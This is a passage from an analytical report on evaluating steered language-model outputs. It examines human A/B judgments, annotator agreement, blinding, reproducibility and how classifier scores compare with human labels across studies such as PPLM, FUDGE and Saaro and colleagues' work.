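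CTRL has no control code that matches the military or space, so the topic comparison covered five of PPLM's seven topics, with 20 pairs for each. CTRL scored 50.0% and BCR 56.0%. In the running text, however, Dathathri and colleagues compare CTRL's 50.0% with 51.7%, which is BCR's score for all seven topics in the ablation study. In that study, BCR averaged about 58% over the five shared topics, but its score of 27.2% on the military lowered the overall figure.

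Even the direct comparison, 56 texts for BCR against 50 for CTRL, is weak evidence that BCR is better. The difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if there were no pair in which the annotators credited only CTRL's text. That is unlikely, because they credited CTRL's text in all 20 pairs on religion, where BCR had scored about 54% in the ablation study.

### BCR beside different rivals

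If an A/B score measured only the system's own texts, it would stay the same whatever the rival. BCR's sentiment scores vary considerably:

| BCR's opponent | BCR texts | BCR's score (%) | Opponent's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, BR and BC | 90 | 73.7 | 19.3 to 41.5 |
| CTRL | 30 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Weighted decoding | 90 | 61.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT2-FT-RL (positive only) | 45 | 84.4 | 13.3 or 26.7 |

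The last cell has two numbers, one half the other, because the paper's summary table and detailed table disagree. Someone probably divided the 12 credited texts by 90, the number of texts for both sentiments, when the comparison covered only the 45 positive ones. If so, the higher figure is correct.

Different samples could explain part of the variation. CTRL produced one text per prefix, so its comparison used a third of BCR's 90 sentiment texts. A random third could easily score four points below the full set. GPT2-FT-RL writes only positive text, so 84.4% should be compared with BCR's 74.8% for positive sentiment, which leaves a gap of about ten points.

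The drop to 61.1% in the comparison with weighted decoding is harder to explain this way. Dathathri and colleagues took BCR's texts for these comparisons from the ablation study, and the 90 pairs would use all of BCR's sentiment texts. If so, the annotators judged the same texts differently. Chance alone could explain the drop, but not very well, because the 95% interval for 61.1% runs from 51% to 71% and excludes 73.7%.

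The difference in BCR's scores doesn't fit the theory that a weak rival makes a text look better. Weighted decoding and GPT2-FT-RL were both weak, but BCR got its lowest score beside one and its highest beside the other.

The fluency ratings suggest another cause. Annotators rated each text's fluency individually, so the rival should have mattered less. Yet BCR's average fluency was 3.29 in the sentiment ablation and 3.75 in the comparison with weighted decoding. For topics, the averages were 3.52 and 3.87. If both tests used the same texts, the annotators applied different standards, perhaps because different people did the rating or because the neighboring texts influenced them.

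*FUDGE* (2021) introduced a steering method that predicts from an unfinished text which words will appear later. It tested the method using PPLM's topics, prefixes and four possible answers. For each rival method, three crowd workers judged each of 420 pairs of texts. The published score is the average share of texts they marked as on topic, with no majority vote.

| Rival | Rival's score (%) | FUDGE's score (%) |
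|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 16 | 78 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24 | 76 |
| PPLM without selection | 45 | 74 |
| Simple weighted decoding | 49 | 75 |

With a "both" answer available, the workers seem to have judged each text largely on its own. The rivals' scores tripled from the first row to the last, but FUDGE's fell by only three points. If the workers had always credited only the better of two on-topic texts, FUDGE would have lost about 19 points in the comparison with weighted decoding, because both texts would be on topic in about 38% of pairs (0.78 × 0.49) and FUDGE would lose half of those.

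The two tests also gave similar scores to the systems they share. The unsteered model scored 11.1% in PPLM's ablation and 16% here, while PPLM without selection scored 46.9% and 45%. This is good evidence that A/B scores for topics are roughly comparable across groups of annotators. BCR's sentiment scores may be unstable because sentiment is harder to judge, or because the samples are small.

### Showing the attribute more and showing it at all

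Annotators still judge which of two texts is more about the topic, not whether either text is about it. For the prefix "The issue focused", the steered space sample described an attack on a checkpoint and mentioned space technology once. The unsteered sample was about how police officers had reacted to several deaths and did not mention space at all. A reader would pick the steered text as more about space, but could reasonably say that it is not about space.

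The answer "neither" should cover such cases, but PPLM's instructions offered it for texts that are equally bad, and these two are not. One annotator might follow the instructions and choose the less bad text, while another might answer "neither".

The opposite error can happen when both texts succeed. If a mildly negative text appears beside a furious one, an annotator who ranks them will credit only the second. This could have lowered the base rate in PPLM's ablation and made the gain from steering look larger than it is, because the unsteered texts always appeared beside texts from another condition, usually a steered one. FUDGE's stable scores suggest that the effect is small for topics. The published figures are not enough to determine its size for sentiment, where strength varies more.

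An absolute judgment, in which a person rates one text at a time, avoids both errors. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 responses from five conditions, giving each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low whenever any one of them is low.

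The paper's own method won between 58% and 67% of its pairs against every alternative, yet its average score was 1.01 out of 2. Someone who saw only the win rates would know that it was the best of the five methods, but not that it earned only about half the possible points. The study derived these wins by comparing ratings that people had given separately. Collecting absolute ratings first is useful because anyone can later convert them into wins and losses, but can't recover them from wins and losses alone.

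### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

A win rate is the share of pairs that one system wins. Unlike PPLM's scores, the win rates of two systems compared with each other cannot both exceed 50%. If annotators must choose one text from each pair, guessing gives 50%, so a win rate of 55% means there is almost no difference between the systems, whereas a PPLM score of 55% might be a great success if the base rate were 5%.

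The win rate depends on how ties are counted. In the CTRL comparison with n = 0, CTRL won 9 pairs, lost 7 and tied 14. Its win rate is 30% of all pairs, 56% of the decided ones, or 53% if each tie counts as half a win. The last figure stays at 53% for every possible n, because it always equals 50% plus half the difference between the two systems' PPLM scores. It therefore shows the difference between the scores but not how high either score is.

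With more than two systems, researchers often summarize the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a positive strength s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

Suppose system A beats B in 60% of decided pairs and B beats C in 75%. Then A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. A is therefore 4.5 times as strong as C and should beat it in 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, of pairs. Researchers can use this method to rank systems that were never compared directly. It can fail when the comparisons are inconsistent, for example if annotators prefer A to B for its strong sentiment but prefer C to A because A sounds exaggerated.

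Only the ratios of the strengths matter in the formula, so the model cannot recover p, the probability that a system's text shows the attribute. Suppose, for example, that each text either shows the attribute or does not, that the two texts in a pair are independent, and that annotators name a winner only when exactly one text shows it. System A then wins with probability p(A) × (1 − p(B)) and loses with probability p(B) × (1 − p(A)). The ratio of A's wins to its losses is the ratio of A's odds, p(A) / (1 − p(A)), to B's, so these odds are the Bradley–Terry strengths.

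Under these assumptions, a system with a success rate of 80% beats one with 50% in four out of five decided pairs. A system with 20% does just as well against one with 6%. The 80% system would be useful for many purposes, but the 20% system fails four times out of five. The ties distinguish the two cases, because "both" is common in the first and almost absent in the second. Reporting "both" and "neither" separately therefore preserves information that a win rate omits.

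### How many pairs a comparison needs

Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, studied how many labels it takes to find the better of two systems when annotators must choose one text. Their rule collects labels until the leading system's share of wins, minus a margin t, exceeds 50%. The margin after n verdicts is

t = √(−ln δ / (2n)),

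where δ is the accepted probability of error. At δ = 0.01, ten verdicts are enough if all ten favor the same system, and no smaller number is ever enough.

They tried the rule on variants of a system that generates sentences with a chosen sentiment, tense and grammatical person. Crowd workers chose the more natural sentence in each pair, so the test measured sentence quality and not control over those attributes. When one variant was much worse, a decision took 11 labels on average with one worker per pair and 70 with a majority vote among seven. Those 70 labels equal ten unanimous verdicts at seven labels each. When two variants were of similar quality, a decision took about 190 labels in one run and 270 in another with one worker per pair, and about 500 with seven.

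Extra annotators per pair were thus not worth their cost, and a researcher with a fixed budget would do better to judge more pairs when the goal is to decide which system is better. Estimating p also requires the individual verdicts to be correct, which is a reason to keep several annotators per pair.

The stated error probability is somewhat too low, because the margin assumes that the number of verdicts was chosen in advance. Checking after every label makes a chance winner more likely. The rule still shows how little 30 pairs can settle. PPLM's comparison with CTRL could contain at most 16 decided pairs. With 16, one system would have to win 15, and CTRL won at most nine.

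### What blinding prevents and what it cannot

Hiding which system wrote each text stops annotators from favoring a system by name, which matters most when they have a stake in the result. Besides describing the nine external annotators, Dathathri and colleagues thank annotators at Uber, HKUST and Caltech, where they themselves worked. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the authors rated the outputs themselves and expected stronger steering to produce stronger emotional expression. People who expect an effect can see it in an ambiguous text.

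The test also shows the two texts in random order because some annotators tend to choose the first one when they are unsure. If the steered text always came first, this habit would raise its score. With random order, the habit helps both systems equally and only makes the results noisier.

Blinding is just as useful for absolute ratings. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two volunteers scored 180 responses one at a time, and an author settled the 17 cases in which their scores differed by at least three points. That author did not know which model had written a response, how strong the steering was, or what score the automatic judge had given. Hiding the automatic score keeps it from influencing the human scores used to check it.

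Blinding can't hide the text itself, so a system's style may reveal which system wrote it. When PPLM steered a continuation of "The pizza" toward space, the model wrote about "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces". An annotator who has seen a few such texts could probably recognize the steered model's output. CTRL was steered for sentiment with control codes for reviews rated 1 or 5, so its output is likely to read like a customer review whatever the prefix. An annotator who recognizes a system's style can judge the text by what they expect from that system instead of by its content.

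Researchers can remove some of these clues when they build the pairs. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues deleted duplicates and paired sentences of similar length, because annotators may prefer shorter or longer ones. Repetition and a reviewer's tone are harder to remove because they are part of what the system produces.

Varying the question is a better defense against a judge that merely recognizes steered outputs. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, steered text and images toward one end of a scale, such as happy or sad. A language model judge saw a steered and an unsteered output in random order and was asked which showed more of one end of the scale, with the end chosen at random each time. If the steering was toward happiness and the judge was asked which output was sadder, the correct answer was the unsteered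 one. A judge that always picked the steered output would therefore be right about half the time, instead of the 100% it would score if the question always matched the steering.

Human annotators could answer the same kind of question, and PPLM's sentiment test could have included it without any new texts. Topics have no opposite, but an evaluator could sometimes ask about a topic that neither system was meant to write about. If annotators still chose the steered text, they would be reacting to its style.

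Researchers also choose the texts before blinding begins. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* compared the best-performing configuration of each method, and BCR's texts had been selected using rankings from PPLM's attribute model. Even unbiased annotators can therefore give these texts a higher score than the system's ordinary output would receive.

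## How reliable are the human judgements?

Two careful annotators can disagree about whether a text is positive, or whether it is about science, even when they don't know which system wrote it. Researchers usually summarize such disagreement in a single number, which is easy to misread because it depends on the texts as well as the annotators.

### How agreement statistics work

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of texts on which two annotators give the same answer. This share can be high even when the annotators are careless. For example, if annotators are asked whether each text is about the military and hardly any are, two who always answer "no" without reading will agree with each other on every text and with a careful annotator on almost every text.

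Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected).

D(expected) is how often two labels would differ if someone drew them at random from all the labels the annotators gave. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A low alpha can mean that the attribute is rare, as the military was in PPLM's unsteered text. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of ten texts is about science and disagree on two. If they both say "yes" to four texts and "no" to the other four, ten of their 20 labels are "yes". Two labels drawn at random then differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.526, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.526 = 0.62. If they instead both say "yes" to one text and "no" to seven, only four labels are "yes". The expected disagreement falls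 to 0.337 and alpha to 0.41, although the annotators still agree on eight texts out of ten.

For ratings on a scale, alpha usually uses squared differences, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Another common statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the texts. Suppose the texts' true averages have a variance of 2, and one reader's ratings vary around them with a variance of 3. The intraclass correlation for a single reader is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Averaging ten readers' ratings reduces the second variance to 0.3 and raises the correlation to 2 / 2.3 = 0.87. The individual readers are no more consistent than before, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings went into each average.

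### CTRLEval's annotators

To test their automatic measure, Ke and colleagues collected ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each survey showed a prefix, the requested attribute, one text from each of four steering systems, and a fifth text that the researchers had damaged, for example by shuffling or deleting sentences. The researchers discarded a submission if the annotator rated the damaged text above the others. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.626 for the sentiment task and 0.622 for the topic task.

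Both values fall slightly short of 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. That guideline suits studies that treat each label as a fact, whereas Ke and colleagues averaged five ratings. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rating, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.89, and a perfect automatic measure could reach a correlation of about 0.94 with these averages. Disagreement among annotators therefore does very little to explain CTRLEval's low correlations.

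One weakness of this calculation is that the published alpha is a single figure per task, although the annotators rated coherence and consistency with the prefix as well as the attribute. Agreement on the attribute alone could be lower than that figure.

Annotators could also pass the damaged-text check while ignoring the attribute question, because shuffling the sentences of an article about religion makes it incoherent but doesn't change its topic. If the rule also covered attribute ratings, it could have removed careful annotators who noticed that the damaged text was the only one on topic.

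### Emotional tone on a rating scale

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, gives much more detail about how readers differ. The researchers steered a version of Llama 3 toward six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, using 19 prompts. They recruited 227 people and excluded 37 who failed a screening test or finished suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 190 rated the texts for each prompt. They saw one text at a time and rated it from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on comprehensibility. The study included no A/B choices and did not test steering toward topics.

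Each participant rated 42 different steered texts, for a total of 7,980 ratings, which is consistent with the published figure of over 7,000. The table shows the average rating of the target emotion without steering and at the highest strength, followed by the intraclass correlations.

| Target emotion | Unsteered | Strength 0.35 | Agreement, one reader | Agreement, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
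| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

When ratings were averaged over ten readers, agreement was 0.71 to 0.87 for five of the emotions, which the paper's summary describes as high. This range leaves out surprise. For a single reader, agreement on the same five emotions was only 0.24 to 0.43, so more than half of the variance in one person's ratings came from something other than the text.

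Surprise has the lowest agreement, but steering hardly changed how surprised the texts sounded. When texts barely differ, almost all of the variance in the ratings comes from the readers, so the intraclass correlation has to be low. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that people are bad at recognizing surprise.

The researchers also report partial eta squared, the share of variance that one factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. Here it measures how much an emotion's ratings depended on which emotion the researchers targeted, averaged over all steering strengths. In their summary, they give 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise. Joy has the highest value, 0.618, even though steering toward joy raised its rating by little more than a point. The unsteered texts already sounded fairly joyful, and steering toward other emotions may have removed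 that joy.

The interaction between target and strength is more informative, because it shows whether the effect of stronger steering on an emotion's rating depends on the target. It was 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear, 0.125 for joy and 0.013 for surprise. These values support the claim of strong effects for disgust and fear and almost none for surprise.

Readers often found several emotions in one text. When the researchers steered toward anger, ratings of disgust and sadness rose too. Such a text would count as a success if readers were asked whether it was angry, but it might not if they were asked to name its main emotion. The same steering method could therefore have quite different success rates depending on the question.

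To pass the screening test, participants read five accounts of real emotional events and had to identify the strongest emotion in at least three. This sensibly excludes people who answer at random, but it also selects readers whose judgements of emotion tend to match the test's labels, so agreement among unscreened readers would probably be lower.

### What else can influence a verdict

Annotators may rate a text higher for the target attribute because it is well written. In *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had sentiment and language quality rated separately, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-2 tuned on film reviews had the highest quality score, 3.99, but scored only 3.53 for sentiment. The researchers' own method scored 3.50 for quality and 4.16 for sentiment. Two systems with quality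 scores below 3 still scored 3.66 and 3.67 for sentiment, higher than the tuned GPT-2.

Fluency did not determine how whole systems scored on sentiment, but it could still have influenced ratings of individual texts. Strong steering tends to raise sentiment and lower fluency, which would hide any tendency of annotators to give fluent texts higher sentiment ratings. To measure that tendency, a researcher could damage a text's grammar without changing its sentiment and compare the ratings of the two versions.

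The wording of the question also affects what annotators measure. In the sentiment test, Liu and colleagues asked how positive each text was, and afterwards subtracted the answer from 6 if the requested sentiment was negative. Annotators could answer without knowing which sentiment had been requested, so they had less reason to rate a text generously for appearing to attempt it. A neutral text scores 3 on this scale, so the 3.53 above is only about half a point better than neutral.

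Their topic question was less precise. It described the topic World with the keywords "world, politics, civilization and war", so one annotator might accept a story about a town council as political, while another might reject it as local.

Unclear wording was also a problem in the style-vector study, where participants received a one-line instruction to rate "comprehensibility" with no definition. The researchers suspect that some judged grammar and repetition while others marked down texts with difficult content. Adding more readers would make the average rating more precise, but it would still combine answers to two different questions.

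*SENSESHIFT* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity in a comparison of 55 pairs of rewritten sentences. It uses separate questions for fit with the surrounding text, fluency and sentiment. For sentiment, raters choose the sentence that better achieves a target between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). If the target is mildly positive, an ecstatic sentence should lose to a mildly positive one, although it would win if raters were choosing the more positive sentence.

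Text length can affect judgements even when annotators are unbiased. If each sentence has a 10% chance of mentioning the topic, a text of three sentences mentions it 27% of the time and a text of six sentences 47% of the time. A reader who accepts any mention will then favour whichever system writes more. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues matched their pairs for length but ran no unmatched comparison, so their results don't show how large the bias would have been. When one system naturally writes longer texts, matched pairs also don't represent its usual output.

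The order of presentation affects single ratings as well as A/B choices. Participants in the style-vector study rated 48 texts, counting repeats of the unsteered one, and took about an hour. Someone who has just read a furious text may rate an irritated one as calm, and attention may fade toward the end. The researchers randomized the order for each person, which spreads these effects evenly over the emotions and strengths. Randomizing also adds random variation to the ratings, so some of the low agreement between single readers may come from what they had read just before. Measuring the size of these effects would require a further step, showing people the same texts in different orders and comparing their ratings.

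Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues accepted only crowd workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and expected them to spend about eight seconds on each pair. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Kappa was 0.69 when one system was clearly worse, but for two systems of similar quality it was 0.27 on one day and 0.38 on another. The recruitment rules and the question were the same each time, so the difficulty of the pairs seems to have affected agreement more than the quality of the workers did. However, the workers were asked about naturalness, and agreement on sentiment or topic could be different.

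None of these studies gave the same texts to crowd workers and trained annotators. The closest evidence is that PPLM's professional annotators and FUDGE's crowd workers gave similar topic scores, which suggests that crowd workers are good enough for judging topics, at least when several of them judge each text.

### Repeating the evaluations

In the ReproHum project, research teams rerun published human evaluations of language systems. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0669-08*, repeated a test of systems that rewrite text in another style, for example with a different sentiment. They closely imitated the original conditions, but their results differed significantly from the original results. They discuss the study's design as a source of the discrepancies.

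This rerun is the closest to the evaluation of steered text, and it is a reason to distrust absolute scores. The ranking of the systems may be more reliable. If a second group of annotators is one point stricter with every system, all the scores change but the order stays the same.

Other reruns were more successful. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had annotators rank three explanations of a fact-checking verdict by how much they covered, for each of 40 inputs. The results differed slightly from those of the original study but supported its main conclusions. Steen and Markert (2025) reran a test of whether paraphrased questions keep their meaning and found it highly reproducible once the original authors had supplied additional material. They warn that the task may have been much easier than comparable ones. Neither study involved a requested topic or sentiment, so these successes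 are weak evidence of how stable judgements of steered text are.

Repeating a human comparison can produce the same winner by a different margin. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues compared their two similar systems on two days, and the same system won both times, but the evidence was much weaker on the first day. The researchers repeatedly drew at random from each day's answers. With one worker per pair and an accepted error of 0.01%, the 500 available pairs were enough to reach a decision in 49% of the draws from the first day's answers, compared with 96% for the second day's.

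Rankings can also depend on which texts researchers select. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed human ratings from 16 datasets in fields such as summarization, translation and storytelling. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the rated texts and ranked the systems on each. In 87.5% of the datasets, five draws did not all give the same ranking, though a swap between two nearly equal systems was enough to count as a difference. A small difference between two steering methods may therefore reflect the choice of texts. Researchers could also draw several subsets and publish the most favorable one. Of 270 papers in which people evaluated only a subset, 39.3% did not describe how it was chosen.

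Even automatic evaluations do not always give the same results when repeated, although they should be much easier to repeat than human ones because the same classifier gives the same text the same score. Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran one in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*. They did not always get the original results, and they found errors in the original work. A failed repetition can therefore come from mistakes in processing or reporting the data rather than from the annotators.

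### Is there a right answer when readers disagree?

The low agreement between single readers gives some reason to doubt that human labels can serve as ground truth. About three quarters of the variance in a single reader's ratings of the sadness of steered texts comes from sources other than the text. It would therefore be unreasonable to treat one such rating as a fact about the text and count a classifier's score as wrong because it differs.

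The usual reply is that individual readers can be wrong as long as the average over readers is stable. In the same study, averages of ten readers were fairly reliable for five emotions but not for surprise.

The two positions lead to different definitions of p, the control success rate. If every text either has the attribute or lacks it, p is the share of texts that have it. Disagreements between readers are then mistakes, and a majority vote is a good way to remove them. If readers can legitimately differ, each text has its own probability of convincing a reader, and p is the average of these probabilities.

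Averaging annotators' verdicts can give a considerably different result from taking a majority vote. If 40% of readers find the attribute in each text, the average is 40%, but a majority vote among very many annotators would credit none of the texts. Since p is defined as the probability that a human reader finds the attribute, the right estimate is the average of the individual verdicts. FUDGE's evaluation used such an average, while PPLM's used majority votes.

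The reply seems stronger than the objection for measuring steering, because p was always meant to describe readers' reactions. But an average hides how opinion is divided. A p of 50% could mean that half the texts convince everyone and the rest convince no one, or that every text convinces half the readers. A company that needs its texts to sound positive to nearly all customers would do better to count the texts that at least nine readers in ten accept.

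The average also depends on who the readers are and what they are asked. The participants in the style-vector study were native English speakers who had passed an emotion test, and two thirds of them lived in the United Kingdom or Canada. Even if the readers in such a group agree closely, they could all be making the same error, such as taking sarcasm literally, and another group could give a different average.

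The error formula for classifiers still holds under this definition, but the true positive rate becomes the probability that the classifier accepts a text when a randomly chosen reader finds the attribute in it, and the false positive rate is redefined in the same way. If 60% of readers find the attribute in a text, the classifier disagrees with some readers whether it accepts the text or not. Even the best possible classifier would therefore have misses and false acceptances, and both rates would depend on the readers. Anyone measuring these rates should use labels from the kind of readers whose reactions p describes.

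## How far do classifier scores agree with people and with one another?

The most direct way to test a classifier score is to have people judge the same texts, but few evaluations of steering include both classifier scores and human judgments. Dathathri and colleagues collected both for sentiment, with between 30 and 90 texts per system, but used only human judgments for topics. The table shows their sentiment results, except for the two conditions in which they selected the best of several samples.

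| System | Human annotators (%) | External classifier (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 (B) | 19.3 | 52.2 | 32.9 |
| Steered, one sample (BC) | 39.6 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| CTRL | 76.7 | 96.6 | 19.9 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9 | 52.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT2-FT-RL (positive only) | 13.3 or 26.7 | 77.8 | 64.5 or 51.1 |

The classifier score is higher in every row. Dathathri and colleagues write that "the same rough story holds" with the classifier, although the gaps between systems are smaller. That description fits the first four rows but not the last. In those four, both measures put CTRL first, steered GPT-2 second, and the other two systems well behind.

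### Why the classifier scores start near 50%

PPLM's annotators could answer "neither", so they would give 0% to a system that never produced the requested sentiment, while the two-label classifier would still give it about 50%. Unsteered GPT-2 and weighted decoding both have classifier scores close to 50%.

A simple model shows how much of the disagreement the floor can explain. Suppose the classifier accepts every text that the annotators credited, plus a fixed share f of the others. If the human score is p, then

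classifier score = p + f × (1 − p).

The unsteered row gives f = (0.522 − 0.193) / (1 − 0.193), or about 41%. This is somewhat below one half, as expected, because some texts that fail a request for positive sentiment are clearly negative, and the classifier correctly rejects them. With the same f, the model predicts scores of 64.2% for steered GPT-2 and 52.0% for weighted decoding, compared with actual scores of 64.4% and 52.2%.

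The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Weighted decoding has almost the same human score as the unsteered model, so only the steered row tests the fit, and with 90 texts an error of several points would have been unsurprising. For CTRL, the model predicts 86%, or about 26 of the 30 texts, but the classifier accepted 29. A result that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The classifier may also accept CTRL's texts more readily because CTRL's control codes for sentiment make it write customer reviews, and the classifier was trained on film reviews.

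Still, most of the disagreement in these four rows seems to come from texts with no clear sentiment. Annotators who had to call every text positive or negative would also have given the unsteered model about 50%. The classifier scores and the annotators' judgments measure different things, and only the annotators' judgments match the definition of the control success rate.

The floor also makes steering look weaker. The human score rose by 20.3 points from the unsteered to the steered model, but the classifier score rose by only 12.2.

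### The reversed ranking of GPT2-FT-RL

In PPLM's main results, GPT2-FT-RL has the lowest human score of the five systems but the second-highest classifier score. Part of this mismatch probably comes from an error in the main table, which gives the human score as 13.3%, while the appendix gives 26.7%.

GPT2-FT-RL was also tested only on requests for positive text, while the other rows average positive and negative requests. On the positive requests alone, annotators judged 3.7% of the texts from unsteered GPT-2 to be positive, 22.2% from weighted decoding, 26.7% from GPT2-FT-RL, 41.5% from steered GPT-2 and 80.0% from CTRL. GPT2-FT-RL is then third of five, and it scores above the unsteered model on both measures. The two measures still disagree only on how it ranks against steered GPT-2, which people rated higher (41.5% against 26.7%) and the classifier rated lower (64.4% against 77.8%).

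Even this may not be a real disagreement, because 64.4% is an average over both sentiments and the paper reports no separate classifier score for positive requests. When researchers request only one sentiment, the floor depends on how often the classifier labels neutral text positive, so it is not necessarily 50%. Suppose that GPT2-FT-RL wrote no negative texts and that the classifier labelled 70% of its neutral ones positive. Its score would be 0.267 + 0.7 × 0.733, or 78%, almost exactly the published figure. A classifier that labelled most neutral text positive would also have scored steered GPT-2 higher on positive requests than on negative ones, which could remove the reversal.

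The classifier may also have misjudged GPT2-FT-RL's text, which was unusual: its average perplexity was 217, compared with 32 to 42 for the other systems in the table. Annotators still gave it an average fluency of 3.31 out of 5, so it wasn't broken. They may also have rated it strictly, because they saw each of its texts beside one that PPLM had both steered and selected. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a score for one sentiment shouldn't appear in the same column as averages over two.

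### When classifiers score too low

Saaro and colleagues found that classifiers understated the success of prompted models, the opposite of what PPLM's results might suggest. They asked each of three models for 10,000 stories of fewer than five sentences: 3,500 positive, 3,500 negative and 3,000 neutral.

The two computational linguists labelled 100 stories from each of the three models. They agreed on 257 of the 300 before discussion and settled the other 43 together. The small multilingual classifier, GPT-5 and a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 each labelled all 30,000 stories. GPT-5 and Llama were both prompted to act as classifiers.

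| Model that wrote the stories | Human labels (%) | Small classifier (%) | Llama 3.2 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.6 |

All nine classifier scores are below the human scores. With only 100 human labels per model, some of these gaps could be due to sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.3-70B's 87% is 79% to 92%, which just includes GPT-5's score.

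People accepted 87 of the 100 labelled stories by Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5 accepted 75 of the same stories, all of which people had also accepted. The published error counts for the three models cover 294 of the 300 labelled stories. Among these, GPT-5 rejected 31 that people had accepted and accepted three that people had rejected.

GPT-5's verdict therefore matched people's on 260 of 294 stories, or 88%. The two linguists had initially agreed on 86%, although agreement was harder for them because they were choosing among three labels rather than between success and failure. On individual stories, GPT-5 was about as reliable as a human annotator. Its totals were still too low because nearly all its errors were in the same direction. The same number of errors in both directions could have cancelled out.

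The error formula for classifiers helps explain why the scores are too low here. Most of the stories were successes, so the classifiers could wrongly reject many stories but wrongly accept only a few. Saaro and colleagues' classifiers could also label a text neutral, which lowers the score a model would get if it ignored the requested sentiment. That score would have been between 30% and 35%, depending on how often the classifier used each label. PPLM's comparison with CTRL suggests that the neutral label matters, because CTRL's human score was also high, but the two-label classifier scored it 20 points higher.

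Saaro and colleagues asked image generators for a certain number of animals. People found the right number in only 5% of the images from one generator, Stable Cascade. Two automatic detectors scored it at about 10% and 9%, and a third at 0%. For the two better generators, which people scored at 61% and 65%, most of the detectors' scores were slightly too low. Whether a classifier scores too high or too low therefore depends on the system it evaluates as well as on the classifier.

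Some of the gap for stories may come from a difference in definitions. The annotators' guidelines give an example of a neutral story in which a woman's car skids into a lamppost and she is shaken but unharmed. A classifier that labels this story negative would be wrong under those guidelines, but many readers would probably agree with the label.

### Scores and rankings can fail separately

A classifier with a large error could still be useful if it ranked systems correctly. To test this, Saaro and colleagues treated each model's success rate as uncertain, with a probability distribution determined by the number of successes and the number of stories. They repeatedly drew a rate for each of two models and took the share of draws in which the first rate was higher as the probability that the first model is better.

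| Source of the labels | Probability that Llama-3.3-70B beats Llama-2-7B | Probability that Llama-2-7B beats Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Small classifier | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The small classifier reversed the human ranking of the first pair with near certainty. With 10,000 stories from each model, a difference of 2.6 points is far too large to be chance, but this calculation ignores the possibility that the classifier treats the two models' stories differently.

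This result is better evidence that the classifier is overconfident than that it ranks these two models in the wrong order. The human labels leave a 15% chance that Llama-2-7B is the better model. On the labelled stories alone, the small classifier accepted 60 by Llama-3.3-70B and 55 by Llama-2-7B, the same order as the human labels give. It ranks Llama-2-7B higher only on the full sets. By chance, Llama-2-7B's labelled stories may have been harder to classify than its others, or less successful. If they were less successful, its true success rate is above 80%.

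The paper's counts include a fourth classifier, labelled FIB, which it does not describe. FIB's scores were by far the lowest, at 48.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, 42.2% for Llama-2-7B and 36.2% for Mistral-7B, the last barely above the floor. But FIB ranked the models in the same order as people did, and its highest and lowest scores were 12 points apart, close to the 11 points between the human ones. GPT-5's scores were much closer to the human scores, but they covered a range of only five points and swapped the last two models. With only three models, FIB could have matched the human order by luck. Still, these results show that a classifier can match the human order without coming close to the human percentages, or the reverse.

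### Three classifiers for each attribute

Most papers on steering report scores from a single classifier, so readers cannot see how much the scores depend on it. Lorandi and Belz compared twelve systems using three sentiment classifiers and three topic classifiers. They generated text from four sets of prompts: PPLM's 35 prefixes, 5,000 prompts from web pages, 1,571 story openings, and 625 image or video captions and similar sentences. They repeated each run with three random seeds and weighted each set's results by its size, so the web prompts account for 69% of each overall score and PPLM's prefixes for about half a percent.

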